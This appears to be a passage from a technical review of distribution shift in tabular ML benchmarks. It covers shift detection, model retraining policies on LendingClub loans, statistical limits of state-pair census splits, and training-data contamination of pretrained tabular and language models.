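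CALD guarantees that when the inputs have not changed, the chance of an alarm is at most about 7%, and the proof does not use the new outcomes. In Target 2 of the invented example, accuracy falls from 82% to 58% but the inputs stay the same, so an alarm would be no more likely than without a shift. If an experimenter reversed every outcome in the test data, an accuracy of 82% would become 18%, but the detection rate would stay at its baseline. Nguyen and colleagues therefore exclude Y|X shift from the scope of their method.

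The same applies to the alarm based on predicted errors, because its error model learns where the classifier made mistakes on the source data. If pay rises and people earning just under $50,000 move above that threshold, the classifier may make new mistakes on the same kinds of people, but the share of flagged records will not change.

### Injected and natural shifts

An injected shift has a known cause, and the experimenter can vary its size. Nguyen and colleagues compared a harmful shift, which rotated the boundary between two artificial classes of points, with a harmless one, which moved the points along the boundary. As the rotation reduced accuracy, CALD's separation of shifted batches from source batches improved from chance to perfect. Small harmless movements left it near chance, but larger ones also caused alarms. The Bank Marketing result could not have separated the effects of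 harmful and harmless shifts, because nobody controlled what changed.

Injected shifts can also make a method look better than it is. Amoukou and colleagues tested their 2024 alarm on four other tabular datasets. They removed most records on one side of an input's median, or one category of an input, from the training data and brought them back after deployment. The alarm detected 83% of the harmful shifts, compared with 48% on the census data. In this design the harm comes from unfamiliar inputs, which are what the alarm can detect. The datasets also differed, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

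Natural shifts show how often inputs and outcomes change together, which determines whether an alarm based on inputs is useful in practice. Injecting one kind of change at a time removes that association. ACSIncome also includes outcomes for the target states, so a researcher could apply DISDE to the harmful shifts that an alarm missed and find out how many came mainly from changes in Y|X.

A sample of target outcomes avoids the limit. If a model's source error is 20%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 420 randomly chosen target records with outcomes to detect a rise to 25% four times in five. That number of records is close to the average delay of the census alarm, and the test works whether the inputs or the outcomes have changed.

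## How these splits differ from shift in systems in use

Experiments on Bank Marketing and ACSIncome usually split a stored dataset once, into two parts. A company using a classifier keeps receiving new records, acts on the predictions, learns some outcomes late and others never, and replaces the model from time to time. Data from lenders, insurers and delivery companies include some of what a single split leaves out.

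### Nine years of loans

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) studied a credit model using 1,347,681 loans that the US company LendingClub granted between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained XGBoost on the loans from before 2010, using ten inputs such as income, credit score and state, and tested it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018.

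The study compared four policies. The first never changed the model. The second recalibrated its probabilities every year on the previous year's outcomes, and the third retrained it every year on the previous three years of loans. The fourth retrained or recalibrated the model only when the inputs had drifted past a threshold, and chose between the two based on the size of the drift and the model's recent performance.

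In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, in percentage points. Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average change in calibration error. Rahman and Tabassum set the cost of each retraining at 5 units and each recalibration at 1.

| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0.032 | 0 |
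| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 3.2 | 0.029 | 12 |

The unchanged model became gradually worse at ranking borrowers after 2012. Recalibration could not fix this, because it adjusts the probabilities but keeps the borrowers in the same order. It did reduce the average calibration error, but the error varied more from year to year, perhaps because each correction also fitted the previous year's noise.

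Yearly retraining raised the average AUC by 0.053. Both models were tested on the same loans, so the gain cannot be explained by later borrowers being harder to rank. A similar change in customers might explain part of the fall in the Portuguese bank's AUC. The amount of training data might explain some of the gain, because LendingClub had only just started lending in 2007 and the original model was probably trained on far fewer loans than the retrained ones. Training a model on an equally small sample of recent loans would show how much of the gain came from newer data.

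The triggered policy kept about three fifths of that gain at a much lower cost. Its reported cost is 12, but the reported actions, one retraining and two recalibrations, add up to 7. The other 5 units are probably the initial training, which wasn't counted for the policy without updates.

The selected policy's lower volatility is weak evidence in its favor. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 pairs of drift thresholds, which produced 23 distinct policies, and picked the least volatile one within a cost limit. They compared the policies on the same nine years reported in the table, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. The 95% intervals for volatility also overlap, and the unchanged model's measured volatility of 0.032 lies just below its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078. This is probably because the resampling placed distant years next to each other, which makes gradual change look abrupt.

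The study does not separate covariate shift from Y|X shift, but it does measure how much performance a model can lose as it ages. That loss depends on how often the model is updated.

### Benchmarks built from industrial tables

The eight datasets in TabReD come closer to commercial use than Bank Marketing or ACSIncome. Rubachev and colleagues took four from Kaggle competitions and four from the production systems of a large technology company. The tasks include predicting insurance sales, loan defaults, house prices, restaurant cooking times and when grocery deliveries will arrive. The median dataset has 261 inputs and about 7 million records before sampling, whereas ACSIncome has ten inputs and the older Bank Marketing file has sixteen.

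Errors can change over time in several ways. On the insurance and housing data, errors grew as the test period went on. On the cooking data, the model did badly at particular times of day. On the loan data, errors fell over time even though the data were drifting, possibly because later outcomes became easier to predict. Rubachev and colleagues point out that the shift still harms such a model's performance, because a model trained on data from the later period would have done better. Most tests on Bank Marketing report a single average over everything after a cut-off date, which hides these patterns.

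Some methods that had done well on older benchmarks lost their advantage on TabReD. TabR and ModernNCA, two neural networks that look up similar past records, had average ranks of 6.0 and 5.6, behind a plain neural network at 5.0 and XGBoost at 2.9. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that noisy and overlapping inputs make it harder to find truly similar records, and that old records may no longer be a good guide.

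*TabDivER* (2026) supports the second reason, describing cases in TabReD where records with similar inputs have different outcomes later on. This looks like Y|X shift in commercial data, although the inputs are only similar, not identical. Its proposed remedy, choosing more varied past records, had small and mixed effects. It raised the AUC of one foundation model, TabPFN-v2, from 0.904 to 0.909 and lowered that of another, TabICL, from 0.919 to 0.916.

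Methods designed for robustness did no better here than on the census data. Rubachev and colleagues tried two, and neither improved on the plain network. One trains the network to represent data from different periods similarly, and the other retrains the network's last layer on the most recent fifth of the training data.

A model that is never retrained can also become less accurate over time. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches worked very well in 2008 and might still have passed a test in 2009, but by 2013 it predicted twice the actual number of cases.

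### A move between states is not a passage of time

Workers in California and South Dakota in 2018 lived under the same federal tax law and national economy, so training on one state and testing on the other leaves out events that change the whole country at once. An analyst can also use either state for training and the other for testing, whereas a company can't train on next year's customers.

Data also usually change step by step over time, and a company sees each step as it happens. Yao and colleagues included only gradual shifts in Wild-Time, reasoning that a model has a better chance of extrapolating a trend than of anticipating a jump. A split between two states has no trend to extrapolate, so methods built for one kind of change may not suit the other. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, a 2025 paper on tables that change over time, notes that most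 adaptive methods need data from the target in advance and treat the shift as a single move between two fixed populations.

*Beyond IID* points out that keeping whole groups apart does not make a task independent of time, and this applies to splits by state. A company that expands from California to South Dakota does so after its Californian data was collected, so it faces a shift in time as well as a shift between states. The 2018 state splits contain only the shift between states.

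Nobody has a reason to deploy the ACSIncome classifier itself, because the survey already records people's income and no decision depends on predicting whether it exceeds $50,000. The task stands in for uses such as credit or marketing. A lender would have other inputs, including a credit history, and US law bars it from using race, sex or marital status to decide on a loan, all of which are ACSIncome inputs. A bank can also work out whether a two-point loss in accuracy matters from what a wasted call or a missed sale costs, but ACSIncome provides no such costs.

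### Decisions, missing outcomes and late outcomes

When a classifier guides decisions, those decisions change the data that come next. If the Portuguese bank had used a classifier in 2009 to call only the higher-scoring half of its clients, the data for 2010 would contain few low-scoring clients, and the bank would not have found out whether some of them had become more willing to save. A successful call can also affect the result of the next one, because a client who has just put money into a term deposit has less to put into another. The public files contain some effects of this second kind but little of the first, because the bank reportedly called its whole database. Predictions made on the census data do not change anyone's income.

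Lenders have a related problem because they learn outcomes only for the people they accept. If a lender accepts 70% of applicants, of whom 10% default, and 35% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all applicants is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 35% = 17.5%. The lender's records show only the 10%. If it relaxes its rules, it will start lending to people unlike anyone whose outcome it knows. Rahman and Tabassum's data cover only granted loans, so their results don't extend to applicants LendingClub turned away. ACSIncome doesn't have this problem, because it has an outcome for every person in the table. Bank Marketing has a milder form of it, because it includes only clients who gave a definite answer.

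Outcomes can also arrive too late to use. A loan granted in December 2014 may default in 2016, yet the yearly retraining policy uses its outcome to train the model for 2015. Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge that they treat each year's outcomes as fully known at the end of the year. If a lender had to wait twelve months for outcomes, its newest usable loans would be about a year older than the study assumes, and retraining would probably help less. The delay hardly matters for the two public datasets, because a marketing call ends with an answer and the survey records income in the same interview as the inputs.

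The software that prepares the inputs changes too. A delivery company might predict cooking time from each restaurant's recent average. If its app began to record an order as ready when the courier collects it instead of when the kitchen finishes, both the input and the outcome would jump even though the kitchens hadn't changed. Researchers can't reliably identify such a change in TabReD, because Rubachev and colleagues could publish only the finished inputs, not the company's code or logs. Neither public dataset comes with such a log, although the new household codes in the 2019 census files are a small documented case of such a change.

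Testing the effect of repeated retraining requires more than one cut-off date. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) arrange the results in a matrix, where the cell in row i and column j gives the performance in period j of a model trained on all data up to period i. The usual temporal split fills one cell. In their experiments on images and text, the models that were most accurate within the training period also lost accuracy fastest afterwards, so the best choice of model can depend on how soon it will be retrained. For each state, the five standard ACSIncome years would give ten cells in which the test year comes after the training period. Ding and colleagues tested a 2014 model on the next four years, which fills four of these cells for the country as a whole.

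### How much evidence a split contains

Bank Marketing has tens of thousands of contacts but only one bank and one crisis. To see why this matters, suppose that the true loss of accuracy differs between comparable banks and crises with a standard deviation of τ. If a study measures the loss at one bank using n later contacts, the variance of its estimate for such banks in general is roughly

τ² + σ²/n,

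where σ²/n is the ordinary sampling error. If τ is 5 percentage points and accuracy is about 80%, 1,000 contacts give a standard error of about 5.2 points, and 100,000 contacts still leave 5.0. Worse, nobody can estimate τ from one bank. *Beyond IID* moves the cut-off date back several times to obtain more test periods from each dataset, which gives a steadier average, but those periods still belong to the same history. The nine years of loans have the same limit, however many borrowers they contain.

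The census offers many states, but pairs of states are not independent trials. Write the loss from state i to state j as

loss(i → j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the general average, aᵢ is the effect of the source state, bⱼ the effect of the target state, and eᵢⱼ whatever is peculiar to the pair. Suppose that each of the last three has a standard deviation of 3 points and that they are unrelated. Treating all 2,550 pairs as independent gives the average loss a standard error of 0.1 points. The correct figure is about 0.6, because the data contain only 51 source effects and 51 target effects. The pairs are then worth about 76 independent ones.

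A study whose pairs all start from California provides weaker evidence because every result contains the same source effect. Its average loss describes models trained in California and has a standard error of at least 3 points as an estimate for other source states. Enabe's five census splits also overlap, with California as the source in two and New York as the source in one and the target in another. Researchers can account for this overlap by resampling whole states instead of pairs.

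Choosing the pairs with the largest measured losses tends to overstate those losses. More records per state would reduce this bias but not always remove it. If the true loss were 3 points for each of 50 target states, and sampling error had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the largest measured loss would average about 6.6 points. A study of that state as an especially severe shift would mostly examine noise. In practice true losses also differ, so the worst pairs' larger losses are partly real, but they are still likely to shrink on fresh records.

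Tuning on target data has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries 200 equally accurate configurations on 600 target records, and any two of them disagree on a tenth of the records. The best score will exceed the true accuracy by about 2.5 points on average, which is more than the difference between many published methods. A researcher can avoid this by making every choice without target data, as Kim and colleagues did in their transfers between states. If a method needs target labels, the methods it is compared with need the same labels for the comparison to be fair.

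### Public tables in the training data of newer models

XGBoost is trained from scratch, so it learns only from the records a researcher gives it. Language models and some tabular foundation models are pretrained, and their training data may have included the test records. A split by date does not prevent this, because a model from 2025 could have been trained on records from before and after a 2009 cut-off.

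Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, demonstrated the danger with two older OpenAI models whose training data ended in 2021. They asked GPT-4 to predict the next day's value of the NASDAQ share index from the previous 20 days. Its average error was 0.07% for 2020 but 1.30% for 2022, after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value gave a smaller error for 2022, 1.20%, so GPT-4 showed no skill on the new data.

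*Real-TabPFN* (2025) trains TabPFN further on real tables, and it lists among them two copies of Bank Marketing from OpenML and a bank telemarketing table from Kaggle. The model's score on Bank Marketing is therefore not a score on unseen data, however a researcher splits the calls. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a later version that should not have this problem, because its training tables were filtered to remove overlap with *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that includes Bank Marketing.

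The standard versions of TabPFN were trained on artificial tables, so they had no direct exposure to benchmark data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) adds that they could still have been exposed indirectly, because developers may choose between versions of a model by their scores on public benchmarks. It also warns that the developers of Real-TabPFN and *TabDPT* (2024), both trained on real data, checked for overlap only with the benchmarks they were using themselves. A comparison of the review's own test tables with the published training lists found a vehicle loan dataset that Real-TabPFN had trained on.

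Such checks can miss copies. *FlexTab* (2026) searched about 300,000 training tables for the 158 tables in its evaluation. Matching identical rows found 8 of them, and a broader comparison of whole tables raised the total to 25. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) explains that the same records often circulate with renamed columns. It examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about 4 million tables, and found that the training data contained the entire test sets of some of the datasets on which the model scored best.

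Gorla and Puduppully also found a simpler source of inflated claims. Tabula-8B did no better than always predicting the most common class on 65 of 165 datasets. This baseline matters for Bank Marketing, where always predicting a refusal is right 88% of the time.

The evidence that language models have seen census income data is strongest for the UCI Adult dataset. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce its first rows word for word, though not rows from the middle of the file. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) gave language models rows with some values hidden and five options for filling the gaps. All six models in their summary beat random guessing on Adult, but this is weak evidence of exposure because general knowledge can help. For example, a person whose relationship is "husband" is almost certainly male.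 Silvestri and colleagues tested neither Bank Marketing nor ACSIncome, and they stress that their method can reveal exposure but cannot rule it out.

Bordt and colleagues tested ACSIncome and found no sign of memorisation. But they built it from the 2022 survey, which was released after the models' training data ended, so the result does not show whether models have memorised the 2018 records that most studies use. Those records are probably still harder to memorise than Adult, because researchers usually generate the table with software from a much larger census file, whereas the first rows of Adult appear in many online tutorials.

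It is less certain how much exposure raises a score. When Bordt and colleagues slightly altered the numbers and format of memorised datasets, accuracy fell by 6 points on average, while the same changes made no difference on new datasets. An advantage of that size could easily decide a comparison with XGBoost. The effect of memorisation on a measured shift is harder to predict. If a model has memorised the source and target equally well, both scores rise and the gap between them may hardly change, but if it has memorised the target better, the higher target score can hide a real loss in accuracy.

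This uncertainty also applies to Zeng and colleagues' language-model embeddings, which won most of their state comparisons on income. General knowledge that pay is lower in one state than in another is a legitimate advantage in those comparisons, because a company entering the state could have it too. In a test over time, such knowledge may include events that had not yet happened at the time of the prediction. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), which turns the census records into written questions, found that models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. A model that had memorised the outcomes would be both confident and right, so this is mild evidence against wholesale memorisation.

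Each new year of the census survey contains answers that no earlier model can have seen, so a researcher can repeat the ACSIncome test on records published after a model's training ended. Bank Marketing has no newer records to test on because its calls stopped in 2010.

### Why researchers still use the two datasets

Anyone can obtain the data and rerun the experiments. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) lists the bank files under a licence that requires only attribution, and ACSIncome under a licence with no conditions. Most companies could not publish comparable records of their customers.

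The origins of both datasets are also well documented, unlike those of some benchmark datasets. Of the 100 that Rubachev and colleagues reviewed, 13 were artificial or untraceable and 11 leaked information about the outcome. Users still need the original files. The copy of Bank Marketing in that review has 10,578 rows and seven inputs, and they mark it as needing a split by date but not as allowing one. Its row count is exactly twice the number of sales in the older original, so the copy probably pairs every sale with one refusal.

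Bank Marketing and ACSIncome have named inputs, which is an advantage over much industrial data. Liu and colleagues could add English ability to the inputs only because the survey had collected it. Rubachev and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of precise information about TabReD's inputs limits some uses of the data. TabReD also contains no medical or social data, so it complements Bank Marketing and ACSIncome rather than replacing them.

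The shifts are also real, and many of the census splits include a Y|X shift, which resampling on age cannot produce. The census data cover 51 states and territories, with a new survey every year, so other researchers can check whether a result from one pair holds for pairs that the original study did not use.

These qualities make the datasets useful for refuting general claims. If someone claims that a method improves accuracy under natural shift in tabular data, a fair test on enough state pairs can show that it does not, even though nobody would deploy the classifier. Success is much weaker evidence for such a claim, because a method that fails on one real shift in ten would still pass five independent tests 59% of the time, and five state pairs that share states amount to fewer than five independent tests.
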